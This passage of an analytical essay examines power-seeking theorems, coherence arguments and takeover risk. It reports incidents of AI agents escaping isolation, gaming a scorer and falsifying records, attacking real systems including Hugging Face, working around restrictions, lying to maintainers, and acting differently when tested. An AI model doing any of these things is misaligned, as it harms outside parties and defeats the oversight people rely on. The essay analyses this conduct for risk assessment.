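The results are based on counting how often each option is best when a reward function's values are rearranged among the states, rather than on assuming a particular goal. If we ignore the left room and assume the agent is very patient, only where it ends up matters. It can end up switched off or in one of the right room's two corners. Rewards of 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to these three states in six ways. Being off gets the 3 in two of them and a corner gets it in the other four, so going right is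 best in four of the six. If the room had 99 corners and every reward were different, being off would be best in only 1 percent of the assignments.

The proof starts with any reward function that makes shutting down the best choice and swaps the reward for being off with the reward for one of the corners, which makes going right the best choice. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so those that favor shutting down can't outnumber those that favor going right.

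In the theorem, "most" means that for every reward function, at least as many of its permutations favor the option with more possibilities as favor the other one. This allows a tie, although Turner and colleagues also show that when the larger option offers something extra, strictly more permutations favor it for some reward functions. The theorem counts permutations without weighting them by probability. Turner and colleagues point out that some permutations may be much more likely than others in practice, since designers usually try to specify good rewards.

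### An infinity that rescaling removes

Turner and colleagues define power by starting with the best total reward an agent can get from a given state, averaged over many possible reward functions. The table shows this average for rewards drawn at random between 0 and 1. In each room, the agent starts in a corner where it can stay.

| Discount rate | Switched off | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|---|
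| 0.9 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 6.5 |
| 0.99 | 50.0 | 58.3 | 66.5 |
| 0.999 | 500.0 | 583.3 | 666.5 |

Every number in the table grows without bound as the discount rate approaches 1. A switched-off agent doesn't become infinitely powerful, of course. Its total grows because the sum covers an ever longer future. Turner and colleagues therefore subtract the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer influence, and rescale:

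$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

Here V\* is the best total available from state s under the reward function R, and 𝔼 is the average over reward functions. Being off now has a power of 0.5, the average of one random reward. The right room has a power of 0.67, the average of the better of two random rewards. The left room has a power of about 0.58, because an agent that prefers the second corner can be there only half the time.

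This infinity implies nothing false about the world, unlike the infinite energy in the hot oven, and the three states come in the same order at every discount rate. Rescaled power also changes continuously all the way to γ = 1, so the limit property matches the limit system.

### How patient and how capable the agent must be

Some of the theorems hold at every discount rate, but they require one option to contain an exact copy of everything the other offers, with only the names of the states changed. The results for more realistic environments concern γ = 1, where only the agent's possible final situations matter. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a move into a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while the other moves keep thousands of final situations within reach. Most reward functions therefore favor staying alive, even though most are unrelated to the game's score.

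Turner and colleagues leave connecting these counts with discount rates just below 1 to future work. But in a finite environment, the optimal policies for any single reward function stop changing once the rate is close enough to 1. Suppose being off gives a reward of 0.9 per step, while the right room gives 0 for one step at the entrance and then 1 per step in its better corner. An agent with a discount rate above 0.9 goes right. If being off gives 0.999 per step, the rate has to be above 0.999. No single threshold works for all reward functions, but both of these agents avoid shutdown at some discount rates below 1.

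The assumption that the agent is optimal matters more. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues describe an environment with 10 to the power of 10<sup>10</sup> actions. From the left state, half of the actions lead to one destination and half to another. From the right state, one action leads to a third destination, one to a fourth, and all the rest to a fifth. With random rewards between 0 and 1, an optimal agent has a power of 0.75 on the right and 0.67 on the left. An agent that has to learn by trial and error will practically never find the two rare actions, so its power on the right is only 0.5, less than the 0.67 on the left. Both agents seek power, but the optimal agent goes right and the learning agent goes left.

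Optimal agents don't always seek power either. Another appendix gives an environment in which one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3. The second action is still best with probability 2/3, because the more powerful position is a detour for most reward functions.

Turner and colleagues proved that optimal policies in finite environments with full information tend to keep options open and avoid shutdown, if the environment has the right structure. They only conjectured that very patient agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else, and they wrote that they did not yet understand when seeking power means disempowering others. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) shows something more modest about resources, which is that an agent's best attainable expected value does not fall if it gains extra options for free and its old options keep their value. But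 acquiring resources usually takes time and may provoke other people to respond, so this result doesn't support Bostrom's claim about unlimited acquisition.

### Counting sheep

Thorstad objects that, even where the theorems apply, avoiding shutdown doesn't show that an agent is dangerous. An agent that wants to disempower humanity would resist being shut down, but so would one that wants to save the whales. Avoiding shutdown does make a dangerous agent harder to stop.

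He also asks what would happen if the designers replaced the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. Each state in Dreamland is harmless, such as counting a particular sheep. If the right room has two corners and Dreamland has 98 states, the count that favored the room now favors Dreamland. If such counts predict behavior, designers can make an agent safe by adding many harmless states. But if they don't, because a sophisticated agent would see little difference between those states, then the original count doesn't show that agents avoid shutdown either.

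An agent trained to do things in the world will plausibly care about differences between states of the world and not about differences between sheep. But counting only different states of the world as separate options for that reason assumes something about what the agent values, and the theorem was supposed to work without such assumptions.

Thorstad's objection to the permutations themselves seems the most damaging. An agent acts on its actual values, regardless of what it would do if they were swapped. In his example, Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives the values of a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of permutations that favor crime without making him any more likely to commit a crime. The count would be evidence about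 an AI system only if training were about as likely to produce one permutation as another.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that the possibility of human override is a disadvantage to an agent whatever its goal, but accepts that the tendencies in the theorems hold across the space of goals, not for any fixed agent.

### An agent with random desires

Gallow grants the assumption that Thorstad rejects and asks what follows from it. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are drawn at random. Before the draw, we don't expect any possible world to satisfy Sia more than any other, and learning how much Sia likes one world doesn't help us predict how much it likes the others. Sia can also care about how an outcome comes about. For example, it might not want to interrupt its calculation of pi to turn humanity into raw material.

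For any one-off choice between two actions with different expected consequences, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, even if one brings far more resources. Tarsney points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that this isn't very reassuring, because even odds that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about. But the even odds reflect complete ignorance about Sia's desires, and they apply just as well to a choice between gardening and dancing.

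Gallow finds that, with three or more options, Sia favors actions that leave less to chance. An action with one certain result is worth whatever Sia thinks that result is worth, which may be a lot or very little. The value of an action with a hundred equally likely results is the average of their values, so it is usually close to the middle and rarely the highest. This bias hardly supports Bostrom's list, since the results of improving one's own mind or inventing new technology are hard to predict.

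In many decisions, Sia is also biased toward keeping its present desires and toward choices that allow more choices later. Suppose that five different prizes come up on five successive days and that taking one ends the game. The first prize is Sia's favorite with a probability of 1/5, so Sia waits on the first day with a probability of 4/5. With a hundred prizes, it waits with a probability of 99/100. This resembles the result of Turner and colleagues, but Gallow shows that the bias toward more choices isn't a bias toward survival. If Sia can either end the game safely or play a round of Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives, a Sia that sticks to its plans will probably play, because most of its possible plans begin with pulling the trigger.

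Gallow finds no general bias toward survival, self-improvement, technology or resources. Whether humans would be in Sia's way also depends on the decision. Eliminating them might remove a threat, but it would also remove the other agents whose actions give Sia choices to make. He concludes that these biases at best weakly support the view that catastrophe is the default outcome of creating a superintelligence.

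### What training leaves open

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) try to make the theorem more applicable to trained agents. They start from the premise that training can't fully determine what an agent values. For example, researchers trained an agent to play the game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the far end, so its behavior fitted two goals equally well, reaching the coin and reaching the end. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

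Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent ends up with a reward function drawn at random from all those that would make its behavior in training optimal. They put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or continue, and from which it can't return to any state it met in training. It can collect the reward for shutting down only once, but it can collect the reward for some other states repeatedly.

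If the agent's goal makes shutting down the best choice, the reward for shutting down must be higher than the reward for any state that the agent can revisit often enough. Swapping the shutdown reward with the reward for one of those states makes the agent prefer to continue. Its behavior in training stays the same, because neither state appeared there. If there are n suitable states, there are n such swaps for every goal that favors shutting down, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals favor continuing, which is 90 percent when n is nine.

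A state is suitable if the agent can expect more than one discounted visit to it. This condition doesn't require a limit. If the state is 100 steps away and the agent can stay there once it arrives, a discount rate of about 0.97 is enough.

The theorem still depends on the random choice of goal, the assumption Thorstad attacks. The CoinRun agent learned a simple rule that fitted its training, whereas a goal drawn at random from the set would have given arbitrary values to every state the agent had never seen. Krakovna and Kramar would like future work to relax this assumption, along with the complete break between old and new situations and the requirement that no reward is negative. The last requirement matters because an agent that receives a negative reward for every step it operates might do better by shutting down.

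Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, relax a different assumption, that the agent is optimal. They show that a retargetable decision-making process is enough for the tendency to appear. Retargetable roughly means that changing the objective can redirect the decisions toward the larger set of outcomes. Many processes qualify, including some that learn from experience. So the tendency does not depend on perfect optimization, although "tendency" still refers to a count of the objectives that lead to power-seeking.

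Turner has become much more critical of the original theorem. In May 2023 he added a note to his post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling it correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". He thinks its picture of what reward does in reinforcement learning is badly unrealistic. An optimal policy maximizes reward by definition, but Turner argues that trained systems generally don't have reward as their goal. He thinks his later work with Tadepalli treats reward more realistically.

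This criticism does not depend on taking a limit, since it would apply even if the agent were only moderately patient and capable. The theorem lacks an account of which goals training produces. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) claims that many goals reward power-seeking, but its argument also explicitly requires that training reinforce such goals and that the resulting systems be able to gain control. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) similarly concludes that the philosophical critiques do not eliminate the concern but change what researchers have to show empirically, which makes the observed behavior of AI agents more important.

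### Nearly absolute power

Tarsney's model leaves out rewards and discounting. His agent maximizes expected utility over a finite list of outcomes, though he is skeptical of the argument that any sufficiently optimized agent must do so. The agent's utilities are random, with no outcome favored in advance and no pattern of preferences ruled out. He defines an agent's power as the range of lotteries over outcomes that it can bring about.

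If one position offers every lottery that a second does and some more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose the first. Survival usually meets this condition, because a destroyed agent gets only the lottery over what happens without it, and a surviving agent could normally get the same lottery by doing nothing. If the first position extends the second's range of lotteries in every direction, as having money or computing power might, the agent is practically certain to choose it.

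Gallow finds results of this kind uninteresting when power means the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, because skill at dancing the Macarena would never hurt either if it required no sacrifice. Tarsney replies that his agent will also take risks to gain power. If a more powerful position is worth 0.8 to the agent, its present position 0.7, and a failed attempt 0, it will accept any risk of failure below 12.5 percent.

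Real options usually involve trade-offs and often can't be ranked by power. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/4, leaving each of the rest at 1/12. An agent that is happy with everything except one terrible outcome prefers the first position, which gives it an acceptable outcome with probability 1 rather than 11/12. An agent that wants just one of the ten outcomes prefers the second, which gives it that outcome with probability 1/4 rather than 1/9. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what a random agent will choose, so predicting an agent's choice requires knowing something about its goals.

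Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, doesn't have this problem. It lets an agent get whatever it wants most, so no position is better. This result doesn't depend on unbounded utility, since all utilities in the model lie between 0 and 1.

Absolute power is an idealization and may be impossible. Tarsney replies with a continuity argument. The expected utility of a position changes smoothly with the range of lotteries it offers, and so does the probability that a random agent chooses it. Suppose an agent can bring about any outcome it likes with a probability of 0.99. If its favorite outcome has a utility of 1 and its least favorite 0, this position is worth at least 0.99 to it, whatever its goals are. If the probability rises to 0.999, so does the minimum value. Absolute power is a good guide to nearly absolute power because the value just short of the limit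 is close to the value at the limit, unlike in Norton's example, where the infinite cylinder was a poor guide to very long ellipsoids.

The argument covers only agents that are offered nearly absolute power, not those that are merely very capable, and it gives no reason to think such power is easier to get. One agent's power also doesn't always come at the expense of another's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all like the same toppings but are so deferential that any of them could get the others to agree to anything, so each has absolute power over the pizza. But when agents want different things and won't defer, an agent that seeks power will also, to some extent, seek to take it from the others.

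An agent has more reason to try to gain power when it expects less without trying. Suppose success brings a position worth 0.99 and failure brings 0. An agent that expects only 0.1 without trying will make the attempt if its chance of success is a little over 10 percent. An agent that already expects 0.95 needs a chance of about 96 percent. Tarsney therefore thinks that instrumental convergence is most useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. If AI systems live in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people can't get close to absolute power and pursuing power is very risky, he thinks it may be of relatively little use in predicting what they will do.

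## Do real AI systems move toward the ideal maximizer?

The agents in the last section maximize expected utility by definition. Developers instead build AI systems by training neural networks, first on text and then on tasks, and the result may or may not behave like a maximizer. Trained systems could resemble Norton's capsules, which approach the infinite cylinder as they lengthen, or his ellipsoids, which stay about 15 percent off however long they get.

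### Sure losses as a source of pressure

*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives the best-known reason to expect AI systems to become more like ideal maximizers. An agent whose choices don't fit any utility function can end up worse off by its own standards and gain nothing in return. The argument is that designers will fix such waste, competitors will exploit it, and an agent that can modify itself has a motive to remove it. Each correction should bring the agent closer to maximizing expected utility.

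Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, uses an agent with circular preferences to illustrate what philosophers call a money pump. The agent prefers apples to bananas, doesn't care whether it has a banana or an orange, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. Suppose it holds a pear. It will pay a cent to have an orange instead, swap the orange for a banana at no charge, pay a cent for an apple, and pay another cent for a pear. It then has a pear again but three cents less, and it will make the same trades again.

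Three objections target the step from "the agent avoids this" to "the agent maximizes expected utility". Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) that any behavior maximizes some utility function. For example, a robot that only twitches maximizes utility perfectly if we assign 1 to every history of the world in which it twitches on schedule and 0 to the rest. The fruit example works only because we assume that the agent cares about fruit and cents. Without such an assumption, coherence rules out no behavior and doesn't imply that the agent wants resources.

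The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that an agent can avoid sure losses without having a utility function. Suppose an agent has no preference between a violin and a painting, and still has none when $10 is added to the painting. It could swap the painting and $10 for the violin, then swap the violin for the painting alone, losing $10. It can avoid this loss by never choosing something worse than an option it has already turned down, which rules out the second swap. Nobody can then exploit the agent's lack of preference between the violin and the painting, even though no single utility function describes its preferences.

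The philosopher Adam Bales set out the argument from exploitation step by step in *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2023) and concluded that it fails, though he thinks the way it fails is useful for modeling advanced AI. The argument also has a practical problem, because a weakness that no trader, rival or designer finds does the agent no harm and so creates no pressure to correct it.

Grace uses the fruit example to consider an agent that tries to correct itself. The agent notices that it sometimes ranks oranges above pears and sometimes below them, so it lowers the value of oranges to that of pears. Now it prefers apples to bananas, bananas to oranges, and pears to apples, and it doesn't care whether it has an orange or a pear. It still loses three cents per round. Grace suspects that steps like this are rarer than steps that help, but she doesn't know, and she doubts that a confused mind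 repairing itself piece by piece must end up with a sensible utility function.

### What an ideal engine says about real ones

In a 2021 debate on this question with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky compared the theory of ideal decisions to thermodynamics. If the steam in an engine is at 500 kelvin and the surroundings are at 300, no design can turn more than 1 − 300/500 = 40 percent of the heat into work. An engineer can therefore reject a plan for a 50 percent engine without looking at the parts. Yudkowsky thought that expected utility has a similar status for minds, and that any system, whatever it is made of, steers events effectively to the extent that its decisions approximate the ideal. Ngo doubted that the theory had earned this status, and wanted to see it yield successful advance predictions about real minds.

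The comparison with engines seems to me to help Ngo at least as much as Yudkowsky.

 

The first steam engines turned about 1 percent of their heat into work. The 40 percent limit applied to them, but it would have been a terrible forecast of their performance. Engines moved toward the limit over the next two centuries because fuel was expensive and people kept redesigning them. A limit doesn't create that pressure, so anyone who expects AI systems to approach the ideal has to explain what pushes them toward it and how strongly.

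Grace treats this as a quantitative question. If coherence creates pressure, that pressure has a finite strength, and how fast it changes a particular system is an empirical question. So is how close to a maximizer a system must be before it becomes dangerous. True utility maximization is computationally intractable, so every physical system falls short of it, just as every chess program falls short of Shannon's full search. Grace uses the term "pseudo-agents" for systems that push toward a goal without being maximizers. A thermostat is near one end of her range, and a machine that keeps your room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research and building a mining empire is near the other.

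She also imagines a robot with a huge number of fixed reflexes, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway, that together keep a house tidy. None of its reflexes makes it think about improving itself, so nothing pushes it to become more coherent. And if systems close to the ideal maximizer are as hard to control as the theory suggests, buyers have a reason to want something milder, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in ways nobody foresaw.

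Companies have since put much effort into agents that carry out long tasks on their own, so demand for goal-directed systems is evidently strong. A useful agent can still be far from a maximizer, but this isn't very reassuring, because an AI system could fall well short of the ideal and still be much better than people at achieving its goals. Deep Blue, for example, was nowhere near perfect play when it beat Kasparov.

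### What a reward does during training

The most obvious pressure toward the ideal maximizer comes from training. In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt with a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The system does not necessarily learn to pursue reward as a result, though Bostrom roughly concluded that it does when he wrote that such methods typically create a system that seeks to maximize a reward signal.

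In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) rejects as nonsense the idea that reinforcement learning trains systems to seek reward. In the equations developers use, the reward mainly controls how strongly each example changes the network. A network rewarded for clear explanations can become good at explaining without representing the reward, much less wanting it. Turner wrote that nobody had yet used reinforcement learning to train a system that deliberately seeks to maximize its reward.

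He is equally critical of counting possible goals, a method he used in his own theorems on power-seeking. He quotes an argument by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope about networks that learn to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of such numbers and about 20,000 possible sums. Nearly all functions that fit the training examples give wrong answers on nearly all the other pairs, because the examples don't constrain the answers there. Counting functions would therefore lead us to expect a trained network to memorize its examples and fail on everything else, but in practice networks learn to add. Training heavily favors some functions over others, so the number of functions of each kind predicts very little about what a network will learn.

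Turner limited his claims to systems that developers train on text and then adjust lightly with human feedback. When a commenter asked about very long training on tasks graded by outcome, he agreed that it might be dangerous, since developers who train a system to act as an agent may well get one. He didn't think catastrophe would follow by default. But this exception matters more than it did in 2024, because developers now use such training to produce their strongest agents.

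### Systematic and random failures

If capable systems approach the ideal maximizer, their mistakes should increasingly look like the competent pursuit of a wrong goal. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) tested this by splitting errors into bias and variance. Bias is how far a system's average result is from the target, and variance is how much its results scatter around that average. With squared errors, the total is the square of the bias plus the variance. Error-incoherence is the paper's term for the share of the total that comes from variance.

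A thermostat set to 20 degrees illustrates the split.

| Temperatures it produces | Bias squared | Variance | Random share of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 23 | 9 | 0 | 0 percent |
| 22 and 24, equally often | 9 | 1 | 10 percent |
| 17 and 23, equally often | 0 | 9 | 100 percent |

The first thermostat behaves as if its goal were 23 degrees. The third behaves as if it had no particular goal, or as if it had the right goal but could not control the temperature.

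Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of open models on programming tasks and on questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. For the programming tasks, they recorded which automatic checks each attempt passed and compared the results with a perfect score.

The random share of the error rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Longer tasks are usually harder, so the attempts at each question were also split at their median length. The longer attempts were markedly more incoherent, although both groups were about equally accurate. But telling a model to reason for longer improved performance and slightly reduced the random share for every model except Sonnet 4.

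Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made fewer errors on all groups of questions. On the easy questions, the remaining errors became more systematic. On the hardest ones, they stayed as random as before or became more so, though this trend was noisy. The paper also reports a survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, animals, famous humans and organizations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those judged more intelligent were judged less coherent. This is weak evidence, since people may find it harder to identify the goals of something complicated.

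In the experiment closest to the question of limits, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate an optimizer that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a curved surface. Each network received the current position, predicted the next step, and then continued from wherever its own prediction led. Larger networks ended up closer to the lowest point, but their bias shrank much faster than their variance, so most of the remaining error was random.

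A larger share of a model's error can be random even as the model moves toward the ideal. Suppose a bigger model cuts the squared bias from 9 to 1 and the variance from 3 to 1. Its total error falls from 12 to 2, while the random share rises from 25 to 50 percent. The bigger model is still the better optimizer. The experiments are evidence against the idea that scale alone removes the randomness, and therefore against the idea of a machine that pursues a mistaken goal with perfect consistency.

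The randomness may also be fairly easy to reduce. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, as theory predicts. Averaging ten answers would cut the variance of the bigger model in my example to 0.1 and the random share of its error to 9 percent. Hägele and colleagues caution that averaging is often impractical for an agent acting in the world, which can't undo its first attempt before making a second.

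The researchers conclude that future failures are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. But their tasks had clear right answers, and they believe the training objectives for these tasks matched what people wanted. They worry that if an objective were wrong, the error it caused would come to dominate, because more capable models would reduce the other errors but not this one. Goodhart's law applies to that case, which the study leaves open. In the tasks it covers, the study supports neither unlimited maximizing nor means-seeking.

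### Models that consume without stopping

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested two language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, for runaway maximization. They built four simple tasks in which more is not always better. In one, the model has to keep a quantity near a target despite random changes. Another has two such quantities. In a third, the model divides a limited harvest between two goods, and each extra unit of a good adds less value than the one before. In the last, the model harvests from a food supply that grows back only if enough is left. They ran each model ten times on each task, for 100 steps per run, and told the model its rewards after every step.

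Both models could usually keep one quantity near its target. With two, they often did well for a while and then lost control. In one run, GPT-4o mini was 309 units above the target for the second quantity at step 31. It had just consumed 15 units, and it kept raising that amount by 5, with a few interruptions, until it consumed 325 units at step 99 and was 10,984 above the target. In a run of the harvest task, Claude 3.5 Haiku began with a reasonable split, 3 of the first good and 7 of the second. From step 11 onward it took 10 of the first and none of the second, and it ended with 1,076 of the first and 154 of the second.

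In the first run, this behavior only superficially resembles the insatiable agent in the theoretical arguments. The reward peaked at the target, so each extra unit lowered the score, and an optimizer of that reward would have stopped consuming. The system may instead have been continuing the obvious pattern in 15, 20, 25, which systems trained to predict text do very well.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose list this among their explanations, along with a tendency to fall back on unlimited maximization when confused. A later abstract of *BioBlue* gives the copying of recent actions as the main hypothesis, and leaves open why the failures appear only with several objectives. Pihlakas and Kuriakose also suggest that in the harvest task, the models may add the two goods together. In that case, 10 of one good and none of the other would count the same as 5 of each, so neglecting one good would carry no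 penalty.

The published runs show that the models can fail but not how often they do, and in some runs the models succeeded to the end. Both models are also small and old by the standards of late 2026. The results are evidence that a language model can behave in an extreme way over a long task even when it seems to understand that it shouldn't, but not that it has an unbounded goal. They also don't show it gathering means to an end, because the extra consumption served no end.

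### Agents that wanted to pass a test

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 comes much closer to what instrumental convergence predicts. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and meant to keep them isolated from each other. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of these agents later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

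Many of these agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible, so they looked for a way to get a passing score without doing the exercise. Within hours they could produce the correct answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI hadn't implemented that check, so the agents spent days on a problem that didn't exist. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

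*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, adds that other agents joined to find solutions to particular tasks or to obtain shared infrastructure and credentials. Information, helpers, access and computing resources are all on the usual lists of instrumental goals. The agents sought them at a finite and fairly ordinary level of capability, and their goal was a passing score, which leaves nothing more to gain once an agent has it.

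So the incident is good evidence for means-seeking but almost no evidence for unlimited maximizing. The agents didn't try to get as much of everything as possible. We don't know whether they would have stopped after passing, because activity wound down only after many of the runs had ended. The incident also may not generalize far, because the test asked the agents to hack, which made attacking another company a smaller step for them than for an agent booking flights. Only a small share of the agents OpenAI had launched joined in.

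Some details don't fit the textbook maximizer. Certain agents risked or gave up their own scores to get information for the group, perhaps partly because many of them thought they were already disqualified and had little to lose. The agents also tried to falsify their records, but mostly to mislead the automated scorer. Greenblatt writes that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. An agent planning to disempower people would presumably have cared more about what people saw.

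The incident also weakens Turner's claim that no trained system deliberately seeks reward. His point about the equations still holds, because a test score is not the signal that adjusts a network during training. But hundreds of agents reasoned explicitly about how a grader worked and what would satisfy it, which is close to the behavior he considered unsupported by evidence. The failure was also systematic and lasted several days, the kind that Hägele and colleagues feared when the objective is wrong. The agents may even have corrected some of one another's errors by sharing results, much as averaging does.

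For METR's account, three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, and they had to leave much of the analysis of about 1,300 very long transcripts to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The numbers are estimates, but the broad pattern doesn't depend on exact figures.

### Narrow goals and real targets

In September 2026, Anthropic assessed a group of its own incidents, which were less extreme. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Claude models in security exercises had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them online. They attacked real systems, including one company's website in four separate runs.

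Anthropic called the actions misaligned but narrow. The models only tried to solve the exercise, and in some cases they tried to stop it. Each incident involved a single copy of Claude, which didn't try to work with other agents or hide what it had done. A model that believes it is in a simulation isn't choosing to harm anyone, so most of these incidents are weak evidence about power-seeking. One follow-up, in which Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, is harder to dismiss. Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, while acknowledging that real harm was now more likely.

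In October 2026 Anthropic reported further unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In most of those cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. This is a modest form of means-seeking, and it doesn't require a general desire for power. A system only has to give more weight to finishing the task than to the reason for the restriction. Neither set of incidents suggests a model that keeps acquiring resources after they stop being useful for its task.

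### A takeover warning without an ideal agent

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, said in a series of lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). He put the risk for the coming year at about 10 percent (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*), up from 4 percent in September. These are personal estimates rather than the output of a model, and a change of that size within two months shows how loosely the evidence constrains them.

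The warning is based on how AI systems are trained, not on coherence theorems or unlimited computing power. Developers train them to get high scores, which is different from training them to help people, and the systems are learning to game the grading. Christiano's example was a Claude agent that the UK AI Security Institute was testing. When human maintainers stood in the way of its task, the agent lied to them and invented a supporter to pressure them. Unlike the models in Anthropic's September assessment, it tried to conceal what it had done.

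For this to end in a takeover, the systems also have to become far more capable than they are now. In an interview with Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), Christiano put the chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow a government within a year at about one in three, if nobody slows down. He expects AI systems to do much of the work of improving AI, with each generation helping to build the next. Feedback of this sort can weaken with little warning, as it did in the case of von Foerster's population curve. But Christiano's argument requires the growth to continue only until AI systems can outmaneuver the people trying to control them, not forever or even for very long.

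That threshold may be well short of absolute power. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports an expert's view that an AI system could recruit human allies and turn people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government then tried to shut it down, the public might not be able to tell whether the AI, the government or a technology company was to blame.

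The warning could therefore be wrong even if the idea of an ideal agent is sound, either because progress slows in time or because developers learn to reward what they actually want. Christiano expects better graders and fixes for known exploits to help for the next few generations of models, but he doesn't give any single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. It can also be hard to tell whether a fix has worked. Christiano said in Toronto that systems can detect when someone is testing them and already adjust their behavior to what the evaluator seems to be looking for.

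## How far should an absurd conclusion lower confidence in the argument?

Many people find a warning like Christiano's absurd, so they trust the reasoning behind it less. Eddington distrusted the argument that stars could collapse for the same reason and was wrong, but it is right to distrust a proof that an oven contains infinite energy. Probability theory limits how confident a person can be in an argument while doubting its conclusion, but it can't identify which conclusions are absurd.

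### Which belief has to give way

If a model entails a conclusion, the conclusion is true whenever the model is, and may be true even if the model is wrong. So the model can't be more probable than the conclusion. Someone who gives the model a 60 percent chance of being right and the conclusion a 1 percent chance has to change at least one of those numbers.

Either probability can change. Suppose the person formed the two opinions separately and only later noticed that the model entails the conclusion. A simple correction treats the opinions as independent, removes the now-impossible combination (a true model with a false conclusion), and rescales the rest to add up to 100 percent. The model falls from 60 percent to 1.5 percent, while the conclusion rises from 1 percent to 2.5 percent. If the person had started with 99 percent for the model and 5 percent for the conclusion, the model would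 fall only to 83 percent and the conclusion would rise to 84 percent, because the initial odds for the model (99 to 1) were stronger than the initial odds against the conclusion (19 to 1).

A sense of absurdity therefore deserves about as much weight as the experience behind it. Eddington had little experience of heavy stars, and people have just as little experience of machines more capable than they are.

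### When the argument may be flawed

Risk assessors often face the opposite problem, an argument that is suspiciously reassuring. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, discuss reports on whether a particle collider could destroy the Earth. If a report puts the probability at one in a billion, that is only the probability if the report's own argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

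$$P(X)=P(A)\times P(X\mid A)+[1-P(A)]\times P(X\mid \text{not }A)$$

where P(X | A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, and P(X | not A) is its probability if the argument is flawed. Suppose the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if it is. The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

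The formula also lowers extremely high estimates. Suppose a limit argument has a 30 percent chance of being sound, and the catastrophe it predicts is 90 percent likely if the argument is sound and 2 percent likely if it isn't. The overall probability of the catastrophe is then 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.284, or about 28 percent. The table keeps the 90 percent fixed and varies the other two numbers.

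| Chance that the argument is sound | Chance of catastrophe if it isn't | Overall chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 2 percent | 28 percent |
| 10 percent | 2 percent | 11 percent |
| 1 percent | 2 percent | 2.9 percent |
| 30 percent | 30 percent | 48 percent |
| 1 percent | 30 percent | 31 percent |

A critic who lowers the argument's chance of being sound from 30 percent to 1 percent cuts the estimated risk by about nine tenths if the catastrophe is otherwise unlikely. But somebody who has other reasons to expect it, such as the behavior of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, might start from the fourth row, where the same criticism would cut the estimate by only about a third. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. Poe was right that a person was hidden inside the Mechanical Turk, even though he argued from the false premise that no machine could play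 chess.

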